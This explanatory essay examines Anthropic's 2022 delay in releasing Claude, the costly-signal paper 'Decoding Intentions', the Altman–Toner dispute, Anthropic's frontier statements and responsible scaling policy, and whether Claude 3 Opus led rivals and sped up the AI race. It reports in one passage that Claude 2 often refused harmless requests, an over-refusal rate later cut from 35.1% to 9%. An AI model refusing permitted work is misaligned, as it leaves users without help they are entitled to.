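Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show they mean what they say about AI. Its main idea is the costly signal, which CSET defines in its summary as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down.

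The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost. A government or company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs upfront, for example by building AI testing facilities. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later, such as ongoing checks on how it uses its chips. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays upfront but may recover, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

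Toner and her co-authors used Claude as an example of installment costs. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" at the expense of future revenue. Orland (2023) quotes them describing the decision as a way to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype", which they thought OpenAI, by contrast, had done with ChatGPT. They also thought the attention ChatGPT attracted had weakened a signal OpenAI tried to send later, the system card it published with GPT-4 to describe the model's risks.

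"Decoding Intentions," a CSET paper, defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will pay a price for backing down. The delay fits this definition badly. Anthropic made no public promise in 2022 to hold Claude back, so it would have paid no price for changing its mind, and its losses came from continuing to delay. The paper's classification of the delay as an installment cost, meaning one that can't be offset over time, is also less certain in hindsight. Anthropic has since built a large business partly on its reputation for caution, so it may have recovered much of what it lost, though nobody could have counted on that in 2022.

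A simple model shows when restraint reveals a company's motives. Let r be the profit a company expects from releasing first, b the value to it of being thought responsible, and h the weight it gives to the harm a race would do. A company that cares only about money holds back if b is greater than r. One that also cares about the harm holds back if b + h is greater than r. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if

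b < r < b + h

because then the company that cares about harm waits and the other releases.

Nobody can admire a company for holding back if they don't know about it, so b is close to zero. Anthropic's silence thus made the delay a poor signal at the time, but better evidence of its motives once the facts came out, because a company looking for credit would have announced the delay unless it expected to tell the story later. Anthropic did mention the delay in March 2023, when it launched Claude, but that does not show that it had planned to in the summer of 2022.

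Much then depends on r, the profit Anthropic expected, which may have been much smaller than the profit OpenAI eventually made. Even ChatGPT's team thought a chatbot was a gamble. Releasing an unfinished product could also have damaged a small company, as Galactica's failure would soon suggest. If Anthropic expected little from a launch, it gave up little by waiting, and the delay proves little. The best evidence that Amodei thought he was giving something up is Perrigo's report that he foresaw fame and fortune, but that report dates from two years later.

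For the delay to work as a signal, outsiders also have to believe the story. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists, among its tests of a signal, how hard it would be to send without doing the thing it stands for. Any laboratory can claim that it once had a remarkable model and kept it private. Anthropic's claim is more believable than most because its April 2022 paper and its outside testers confirm that the model existed, though not why the company held it back.

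### Altman's objection and the OpenAI board

According to a New York Times passage copied on Readwise, Altman met Toner a few weeks before the board dismissed him, and complained in an email to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's approach. Futurism, citing the same email, reports that he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how outsiders can judge the intentions of those developing AI.

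Toner and Altman both had a point. The paper was mostly about governments, and it discussed the two companies in only a small part of one of its three case studies. Still, it was unusual for a director of one company to publish a comparison that favoured its main rival, and an investigator could have quoted it. Altman's reaction also suggests that a competitor had finally taken Anthropic's delay seriously as a signal, a year later and through Toner's paper.

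What Altman did next is disputed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a New Yorker report by Charles Duhigg, in which a source said that Altman had set board members against one another to force Toner out. A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), called the paper a pretext. He argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which Altman could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern inferred this motive from the number of votes on the board and offered no inside knowledge.

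The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Axios (2023) called the paper "one source of tension". In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner attributed the dismissal more broadly to repeated dishonesty by Altman. She said that after the paper appeared he lied to other directors to get her off the board, but that the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal by then. If so, the quarrel was a contributing cause at most. OpenAI's new board replied that a law firm's review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

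While looking for a way out of the crisis, OpenAI's old board spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two laboratories under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later said in a deposition that the board had considered the idea "extremely briefly". News of it still infuriated many OpenAI employees, according to Daily Sabah, and they stayed angry at Anthropic after Altman returned.

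## Anthropic's documented statements about the frontier, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic made no public promise when it held Claude back in 2022. But between 2021 and 2023 its founders described their attitude to the frontier several times, in interviews, an essay, a fundraising deck and a safety policy. Critics returned to these statements after Claude 3 Opus came out. The main question is whether Anthropic could have released the best model in the world without contradicting them. Later reports by investors and others of what the founders said in private are separate evidence.

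### The founders' early interviews

Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement doesn't settle much, because it did not mention where the company meant to stand relative to other laboratories.

Dario Amodei was more specific in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast interview published on 4 March 2022 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The host, Lucas Perry, asked how Anthropic fitted into the race to build ever larger models. Amodei called it a balance. He thought Anthropic should build large models because its safety research needed them, but should not be "racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger" than other organisations' models, or try to create hype about giant models. It should do its safety work, he said, on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

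Anthropic trained the first Claude that spring, so Amodei was setting out this approach just as the company was about to need it.

He was talking about building models, and a limit on that is in one respect stricter than a promise about releases, because a company can't release a model it never trained. But he said "I think" and "should", which is how people describe a policy they favour, and he wasn't promising anything to anyone. Anthropic could also have trained a model slightly bigger than its rivals' models, or a better one of the same size, without building one that was "way bigger".

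In the same interview, Amodei gave an example that suggests how close "reasonably close" has to be. To show how suddenly a skill can appear, he said that a model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets the sum right 70 or 80% of the time. That is a twentyfold increase in size, or a little over four doublings. A laboratory whose biggest model was half the size of the leader's would be only one doubling behind, so it would see most such changes in its own models.

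Daniela Amodei said that laboratories that did not want to advance race dynamics had no clear guidelines to follow, and each was working it out alone. She had previously worked at the payments company Stripe, where financial regulation had constrained even a small firm. She hoped that industry bodies would set standards within a few years. Until then, outsiders had no agreed way to judge what counted as racing ahead, which also makes Anthropic's later statements about racing hard to assess.

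She also described capabilities research as the "central pillar" of the company's work, with safety research wrapped around it like a helix, and said that Anthropic might deploy systems later. Anyone who listened to the whole interview would have expected the company to keep building bigger models.

### Core Views on AI Safety

On 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude, Anthropic explained its strategy at length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). People who believe Anthropic promised not to push the frontier often cite one paragraph of the essay about capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general.

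Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything. It said it had held Claude back in 2022 and had begun deploying it now that the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was smaller.

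Anthropic was firmest about publishing. It promised only to take care with demonstrations. For releases, it explained one past decision but set no rule for future models. It did not offer to limit training, and in the same paragraph it explained that capabilities research produces and improves the models its safety researchers study.

The remark about the gap comes closest to a rule about releases, but it only explains the delay if Claude had been ahead of the public models in 2022. By March 2023 the gap was "smaller" rather than closed, so Anthropic apparently thought Claude might still be slightly better than anything the public could use, and it released Claude anyway. On this reading, the company wanted to avoid a big jump in what the public could see but would accept a small lead. The paragraph's wording does not support the stronger reading that Anthropic would always stay behind. OpenAI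 released GPT-4 on the day Claude launched, which put Claude behind, so the question of a small lead did not come up.

The sentence about the "rate" of progress is also hard to enforce, because a company that releases the world's best model can always argue that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it, and nobody can test that claim.

Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to stop safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". In a footnote, it rejected studying rivals' models as a way around this trade-off, arguing that researchers need models built in-house to study their internal workings, fine-tune them or apply reinforcement learning to them. If outside access were good enough for most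 safety research, Anthropic would lose much of its reason to train frontier models.

In another footnote, Anthropic forecast that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year. A company that intended to stay near the frontier would have to increase its own training computation at about that pace, however fast it wanted the field to progress.

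Some critics find a stricter promise in a different part of the essay. Anthropic wrote that in the most pessimistic of its scenarios, where nobody can make advanced AI safe, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". It added that it should always act as if it might be in such a scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, treats this as a commitment. It is a commitment of a kind, but a narrow one. Anthropic also wrote that the systems available in 2023 posed no imminent concern, so the passage had no bearing on whether Claude could be better than GPT-4.

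Anthropic announced that it planned to make binding, "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The plan did not depend on what its rivals had built.

### Claude 1 and Claude 2 against GPT-4

For the rest of 2023, Anthropic's best public model was weaker overall than OpenAI's. OpenAI published test scores in its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, and Anthropic published its own in the Claude 2 model card that July. Both documents include results for several of the same standard tests, including these three. Claude 1.3 was a later version of the first Claude.

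| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 85.2% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 56.0% | 71.2% | 67.0% |

The companies did not prompt their models in exactly the same way, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap on MMLU is too large to explain that way. Claude 2 got about 1.6 times as many questions wrong as GPT-4. Claude 1.3 had trailed GPT-4 by 9.4 points, and Claude 2 narrowed that gap by only 1.5 points. But Claude 2's published score on programming was higher than GPT-4's.

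After holding Claude back and writing that it did not wish to speed up AI progress, Anthropic twice released a model that most people would have ranked below OpenAI's. The Effective Altruism Forum post alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave people the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and little in 2023 would have corrected that impression.

But a company trying and failing to overtake OpenAI with far less computing power would have released much the same models. Anthropic's position behind the lead in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once it could take the lead. Anthropic advertised the programming score when it launched the model, which is slight evidence against a strict policy of staying behind.

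The word "frontier" adds to the confusion. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy referred to "Claude 2 and similar frontier models", although GPT-4 was better on most tests. It used "frontier model" for any model in the leading group. A company can have models in that group for years without advancing the capability frontier, so Anthropic's description of itself as a frontier laboratory was consistent with a policy of staying behind but did not commit it to one.

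### The fundraising deck

In early April 2023, about a month after the Core Views essay, the news site TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors, including a pitch deck for its next funding round. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises that report. Anthropic hoped to compete with OpenAI, enter a dozen major industries and raise $5 billion over two years, about seven times the $704 million it had raised in its first two rounds.

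The deck described a "frontier model", called Claude-Next, that Anthropic planned to build over the following 18 months. It would be ten times more powerful than existing models and cost a billion dollars to develop. Anthropic estimated that training it would take 10^25 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, on a cluster with "tens of thousands of GPUs". AIwire compared this with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which peaks at 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed the training would take 105 days.

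Anthropic also told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It believed the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The public knows the deck only through the passages that reporters quoted, and Anthropic had not responded to AIwire's request for comment by the time of publication. The complete deck may have contained plenty about safety. It was also a sales document, in which companies tend to describe the future they would like. Still, the quoted passages are Anthropic's own words, and they are in tension with an essay in which it had written a few weeks earlier that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress.

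The plan for Claude-Next is more consistent with the essay than it appears. Anthropic's forecast of fourfold growth a year implies that the largest models would use about eight times as much computation after 18 months. A model ten times more powerful than those of early 2023, released in late 2024, might then be roughly level with its competitors. The comparison is loose, because "powerful" could mean something other than computation, but a company that only wanted to keep up would have needed a plan of about this size.

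In a podcast interview that summer, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had each cost something like $100 million, and Amodei said the general order of magnitude was not wrong. A billion dollars for Claude-Next was therefore about ten times the cost of a frontier model at the time.

Patel then asked what Anthropic would do in two or three years, when its giant competitors might be spending $10 billion on a single training run. Amodei gave three possible answers. If staying on the frontier cost too much, Anthropic should instead see what it could learn from weaker models, though he doubted that this would be worth much. It could also "find a way" and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were better than they appeared because Anthropic's example could push other companies to behave well. Finally, if models became seriously dangerous at that scale,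 companies or governments might decide to slow down, which Anthropic would support.

In March 2022 Amodei wanted models reasonably close to the state of the art. By mid-2023 he was discussing how to stay on the frontier, and he did not mention deliberately staying behind the best public model as an aim. The change in wording may only reflect Patel's question, which assumed that safety required being on the frontier. But Amodei didn't correct the assumption, and he thought being there did more good than harm.

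### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic made the binding promise it had announced in Core Views. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below. The company placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe, and thought other companies' frontier models probably belonged there too.

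A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level.

For this to work, Anthropic had to detect that a model was approaching a dangerous level before it got there. The company would test its models whenever their effective computation had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computation counts better training methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model's effective computation was still a factor of about six below the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided a warning at one test, its effective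 computation could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. The company acknowledged that its tests were new and incomplete.

The policy's requirements do not depend on where Anthropic stands relative to its rivals. If Anthropic had built a model in late 2023 that was much better than GPT-4 and showed no ASL-3 warning signs, the policy would have let it release the model with ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. The policy could also have stopped it from releasing a model weaker than a rival's.

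Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote in a footnote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's grounds for holding a model back changed between March and September 2023. Core Views justified releasing Claude by comparing it with other public models, while the September policy judged each model by its own dangers. The policy is much easier to check, and it is stricter for the most dangerous models. But it does not address Anthropic's worry in 2022 that even a harmless chatbot might start a race. Anthropic did not withdraw the earlier statement or explain how it fitted with the policy.

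Rivals appear in one place in the policy. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In that case competition would be a reason for Anthropic to go faster, but only after it had consulted governments.

In the post that introduced the policy, Anthropic hoped that other leading laboratories would adopt similar rules and create a "race to the top", in which they would have to solve safety problems before building stronger models. It also assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the British government's proposals, Anthropic described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally,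 so it was willing to accept limits that its rivals had not. It called these limits its current best guess, and the board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was gradually gaining the power to appoint most of the directors. The promise to pause changed in the third version, in 2026.

### How one strategy could contain both

| Date | Statement | What would have contradicted it | Could Anthropic release the world's best model? |
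|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Funding announcement | Nothing to do with rivals | Silent |
| March 2022 | Amodei's interview with the Future of Life Institute | Training a far bigger model than anyone else | Yes, if its lead was modest |
| March 2023 | Core Views | Routinely publishing capabilities research and, arguably, releasing a model far ahead of the public ones | Silent on future models, though a small lead seems acceptable |
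| April 2023 | Fundraising deck, as reported | Dropping out of the leading group | Yes, and possibly the aim |
| Mid-2023 | Amodei's interview with Patel | Staying on the frontier at any cost | Silent |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Training or releasing a model without the safeguards for its level | Yes, with those safeguards |

Anthropic did not rule out releasing the best model in any of these statements. It came nearest in the 2022 interview and in Core Views, and the natural reading of both is that it objected to a large lead.

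The deck's claim about 2025 and 2026 might fit the cautious statements if "anyone" meant new companies. Anthropic would then have been planning to belong to a small group that newcomers could not catch, while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind it. The deck's plural "companies" supports this reading. But the reading is odd for a pitch in which Anthropic asked investors for billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI. Most of them would probably have assumed that OpenAI was among the companies that could be left behind.

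Anthropic might also have meant to train the best model without releasing it immediately. The deck's claim was about training, and the company had already held back a strong model once. Doing so again would let its researchers study the best system without showing the public anything new. Anthropic could do this for some months, but it was seeking $5 billion to enter a dozen industries, and investors putting in that much would want it to sell its best work.

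A third possibility is that the restraint was temporary, since holding back would achieve less once ChatGPT had started the race. If Anthropic also believed that no one could catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026, it had a strong reason to be in front by then. This explanation fits all the documents reasonably well, as well as Amodei's later account of feeling free to release Claude once another company had gone first. But Anthropic never told readers of Core Views that its reluctance might be temporary.

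Or the company may have stressed different things to different audiences, as companies often do, and never settled on a single position. In his notes on Core Views, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. The founders, funders, staff and the company itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", he wrote, and if Anthropic claimed that it would resist them, it needed to explain how. The deck shows one such incentive, since Anthropic had to persuade investors that it might win in order to pay for the models it wanted.

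## Claude 3 Opus in March 2024: did it pass the frontier, and did that speed the race?

While Anthropic's best public model was weaker than GPT-4, nobody could tell what the company would do with a better one. On 4 March 2024 it launched Claude 3, a family of three models named, from least to most capable, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic wrote that the family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and claimed that Opus outperformed its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

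Some critics said that the launch broke a promise, and others worried that it would make rivals hurry. How seriously to take that worry depends on how far ahead Opus was and what OpenAI and Google did next.

### The scores Anthropic published

*The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's model card for the launch, compared Opus with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The last column below covers GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version that OpenAI released in November 2023. It draws on scores that the AI researcher Lawrence Chan compiled from other people's tests.

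| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 86.8% | 86.4% | 83.7% | No like-for-like score |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 50.4% | 35.7% | No score | No score |
| MATH: competition mathematics | 61% | 52.9% | 53.2% | Ahead of Opus |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 95.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | Ahead of Opus |
| HumanEval: programming | 84.9% | 67.0% | 74.4% | Ahead of Opus |
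| MGSM: school mathematics in several languages | 90.7% | 74.5% | 79.0% | No score |
| BIG-Bench-Hard: a mixture of reasoning tasks | 86.8% | 83.1% | 83.6% | Ahead of Opus |
| DROP: questions about a passage, often needing arithmetic | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.4 | Ahead of Opus |

Opus beat Gemini Ultra on all eight text tests for which the model card gives both scores, and it beat GPT-4 on eleven of twelve. On four of those eleven, including MMLU, it led GPT-4 by one percentage point or less. On the twelfth test, a set of biomedical questions, the winner depended on whether the models saw worked examples first.

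Opus's result on GPQA impressed people most. Specialists agree on the answers to GPQA's questions, but experts in other fields get them wrong even after more than half an hour with the internet. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 scored about 36% and Opus about 50%, while specialists score between 60% and 80% in their own fields. Opus scored 59.5% when Anthropic had it answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer.

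As with the 2023 scores, small gaps mean little because the companies prompted their models differently. On GSM8K, Opus was given no worked examples, GPT-4 was given five, and Google took the majority answer from 32 attempts by Gemini Ultra. Differences in prompting probably can't explain the gap on HumanEval, where all three models were given no examples and Opus failed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-4.

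Opus was less impressive outside these text tests. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the American law school admission test (163 against 161) and on two of the three parts of a general graduate entrance exam, but Opus was well ahead on a bar exam (85% against 75.7%). Opus tied with Gemini Ultra at 59.4% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and Gemini Ultra was ahead on visual mathematics problems.

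The bigger problem was that most of the GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's March 2023 report, so Anthropic was comparing Opus with a model almost a year old. OpenAI had since released two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In a footnote to its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the main table covered models that were on sale and had published results, and that engineers who had optimised their prompts had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. The model card has a similar footnote.

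The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 lags behind GPT-4 Turbo* explains that Anthropic's main table used the older GPT-4 because OpenAI had published benchmark results only for that model. That was a defensible reason, but a customer choosing a model in March 2024 would have been comparing Opus with GPT-4 Turbo.

Chan compared the versions in a forum post, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, and found that the November version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had scores. The Decoder put the difference at a few percentage points. Chan set MMLU aside because the GPT-4 Turbo score relied on an elaborate prompting method that Anthropic presumably had not used. Careful prompting may also have raised some of the other GPT-4 Turbo scores, so the model's real advantage could have been smaller.

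Nobody had published a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo, but Chan thought Opus probably beat every version of GPT-4 on that test. Anthropic's claim to lead on most common tests was accurate for the models in its main table, but its claim to lead the frontier was much weaker. The scores available that month put OpenAI's best public model slightly ahead on almost every test except GPQA.

### What other people measured

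The newsletter Understanding AI gave Claude 3 the same challenges it had given Google's Gemini a couple of weeks earlier. Gemini Ultra had lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways. The newsletter's article *Claude 3* judged that Claude had matched GPT-4 without adding any major new abilities. One commenter on Chan's post tested the models on 267 Connections puzzles, from a New York Times game in which players sort words into groups with a hidden link. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next model 17.7. However, some early users found Opus better at coding and mathematics than its scores suggested.

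The result that got the most attention came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. As with the scores Anthropic's preference model gave to replies, the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead only about 51%.

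In late March, Claude 3 passed GPT-4 on the site for the first time. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, told Ars Technica that the best available models now came from a vendor other than OpenAI. He found this reassuring but noted that GPT-4 was over a year old and that rivals had needed that year to catch up. Earlier that month, according to another commenter on Chan's post, voters preferred Opus to the original versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo.

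A model that answers more questions will win more votes, even if it is no better at the difficult ones. Claude 2 had often refused harmless requests. On a test made of such requests, Anthropic's rate of wrong refusals fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Opus.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, offers a broader measure. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a composite score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

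Epoch AI revises the index as it adds results, so the scores differ slightly between editions. In the table published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Opus 126.6. In a September 2026 edition, they score 126.2 and 126.5. In both editions, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in April 2024 scores higher than Opus.

These gaps are small when measured in time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, a one-point gap is about three and a half weeks of progress.

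| Comparison | Earlier edition | In weeks | September 2026 edition | In weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus ahead of the original GPT-4 | 0.8 points | 2.7 | 0.3 points | 1.1 |
| April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Opus | 0.7 points | 2.4 | 1.1 points | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) ahead of Opus | 1.8 points | 6.1 | 2.3 points | 7.9 |

At the slower rate before the launch, Opus's lead over GPT-4 was equal to two to five weeks of progress, but the data don't support even that much precision. In the later edition, the 90% confidence interval for Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9, entirely inside the interval for GPT-4, so the index can't show with any confidence which model was better.

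The September 2026 edition also differs from Chan's findings on two points. It puts the earlier GPT-4 Turbo at 126.0, half a point below Opus, though Chan found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every shared test. Anthropic's GPQA comparison used a score from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Chan thought was stronger than the original but Epoch rates more than four points lower. If Epoch is right, that comparison was too favorable to Opus.

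Opus either matched the best public models or moved slightly ahead of them for a few weeks. OpenAI's April version of GPT-4 Turbo came out 36 days after Opus launched. Opus's GPQA score is the strongest evidence for a real advance, since no other public model had come close to it.

The capability frontier, which includes unreleased models, is harder to judge. When Claude 3 launched, Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro but not yet released it widely, and OpenAI had probably built much of GPT-4o, which it released 70 days later. Opus was therefore probably never the most capable model in existence, though nobody outside OpenAI and Google could check.

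This limits the direct effect of the launch. If OpenAI's plans did not change, the public frontier on 9 April was the same as it would have been without Claude 3, so any lasting harm had to come from how rivals reacted.

### How a launch can make rivals hurry

A launch can speed up the race by showing rivals what is possible, threatening their revenue, or drawing more investment into the field. The releases that followed Claude 3 allow a rough check on all three.

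| Release | Developer | Date | Days after Claude 3 | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 36 | 127.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 45 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 70 | 128.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | Google | 14 May 2024 | 71 | 127.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 141 | 129.0 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 192 | 135.8 |
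| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 360 | 137.6 |

In 2022 rivals learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot. They had much less to learn from Claude 3. GPT-4 had been available for a year, and Gemini Ultra had outscored GPT-4 on six of eight tests in Anthropic's own table. Claude 3's GPQA score was new, and researchers elsewhere may have wondered how Anthropic had achieved it. The one clue in the model card is that the training data included text Anthropic had generated itself, but there are no details of how.

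The largest advance after Claude 3 Opus launched came from a different approach. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, scored almost seven points higher on Epoch's index than the previous month's version of GPT-4o. Anthropic adopted that approach later, so it seems to have learned from OpenAI on the most important technical step of 2024.

The threat to revenue was more serious. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers fairly easily, and Claude 3 gave them reasons to. Willison noted that Sonnet was cheaper than any GPT-4 model and that Haiku would be cheaper even than GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's budget model. He wondered whether OpenAI would cut its prices in response. Opus, however, cost more than GPT-4 Turbo. It was priced at $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $75 per million output tokens,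 compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

A company that fears losing customers may release its next model sooner by shortening some stage of development. OpenAI needed a model better than Opus, so it could not have skipped much training, but it could have cut user testing or red-teaming. With a model like GPT-4o, the direct danger was probably small. The greater worry is that a company used to short testing will continue it when its models are dangerous.

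OpenAI's release dates are only weak evidence that it hurried. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo looks like a reply because it came two weeks after Claude passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, but it was also roughly on schedule. OpenAI had released earlier versions on 6 November and 25 January, 80 days apart, and the April version followed 75 days later.

GPT-4o is a better candidate, since OpenAI released it only 34 days later. But it came out a day before Google's updated Gemini 1.5 Pro, so OpenAI may well have had Google in mind. Some commentators expected Claude 3 to push OpenAI into releasing GPT-5 quickly, but GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3's launch.

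Outsiders cannot tell from release dates whether OpenAI cut its testing short, because a company can release a model on schedule after spending only half the planned time on safety.

The third worry was that a strong model would bring Anthropic more money, which it would spend on larger models that others would then have to match. Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck had described such a plan. But that money might otherwise have gone to competitors, and defenders of the release based their main argument on this.

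### The argument that competition starves the leader

If OpenAI alone has a clearly superior model, it can charge high prices, and investors who expect those profits to last will give it a great deal of money. If Anthropic then offers a comparable model, OpenAI can't charge as much, and investors who don't know which company will win have less reason to expect large profits from either. OpenAI then has less money for its next model. On this view, people who fear very powerful AI should have welcomed Claude 3.

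The argument depends on how much money the competition attracts in total. Say investors would have given OpenAI an amount X if it had led alone, and that with two strong suppliers each company gets a fraction s of X. OpenAI has less money whenever s is below 1. The two companies together have less money only if

2s < 1

that is, if each gets less than half of X. One defender of the release suggested a third, which would cut OpenAI's funds by two-thirds and total funds by one-third. If each company instead got 60% of X, OpenAI would be poorer but the two together would have 20% more to spend.

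Nobody knows the real value of s. Under Chan's post, one commenter suggested that Anthropic's fundraising diverted money from more dangerous organisations. Another doubted that it had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. The first commenter largely agreed, and suggested that the venture capital would mostly have gone to other start-ups and Google's money would have gone into its own research. He conceded that a typical start-up, even one that cared nothing about safety, might have sped up AI less than Anthropic did.

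Events in the following months supported the part of the argument about prices. OpenAI priced GPT-4o at half the rate of GPT-4 Turbo, and by 18 July it was also selling GPT-4o mini, a small model that scores slightly higher than Opus on Epoch's index. Claude 3 probably contributed to the lower prices, but Google was competing too, Meta was giving away its Llama models, and companies were finding cheaper ways to run models of a given quality. OpenAI may also have cut prices because its costs fell, in which case the cuts would not have hurt its profits.

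The argument about funds held up less well. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was too small for it to have taken much from OpenAI directly. Even if it had, a leader with less money might not slow down. A company with a rival close behind has less money than one far ahead, but more reason to spend it. Economists have argued for decades about which effect is stronger, and the answer varies by industry.

Anthropic gave a different defence in its announcement, writing that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. This is the reasoning behind its race to the top. But OpenAI published its own framework for dealing with dangerous capabilities in December 2023, a few months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and while Claude 2 was still weaker than GPT-4, so if Anthropic influenced that decision, it did so without having the leading model.

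### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch estimates that AI progress accelerated sharply in April 2024, the month after the launch, and that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster from then on. People who believe Claude 3 sped up the race could cite this as evidence.

Epoch links the change to reasoning models such as o1 and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Its September 2026 analysis gives this some support. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while models without the new kind of reasoning have improved by only 6.

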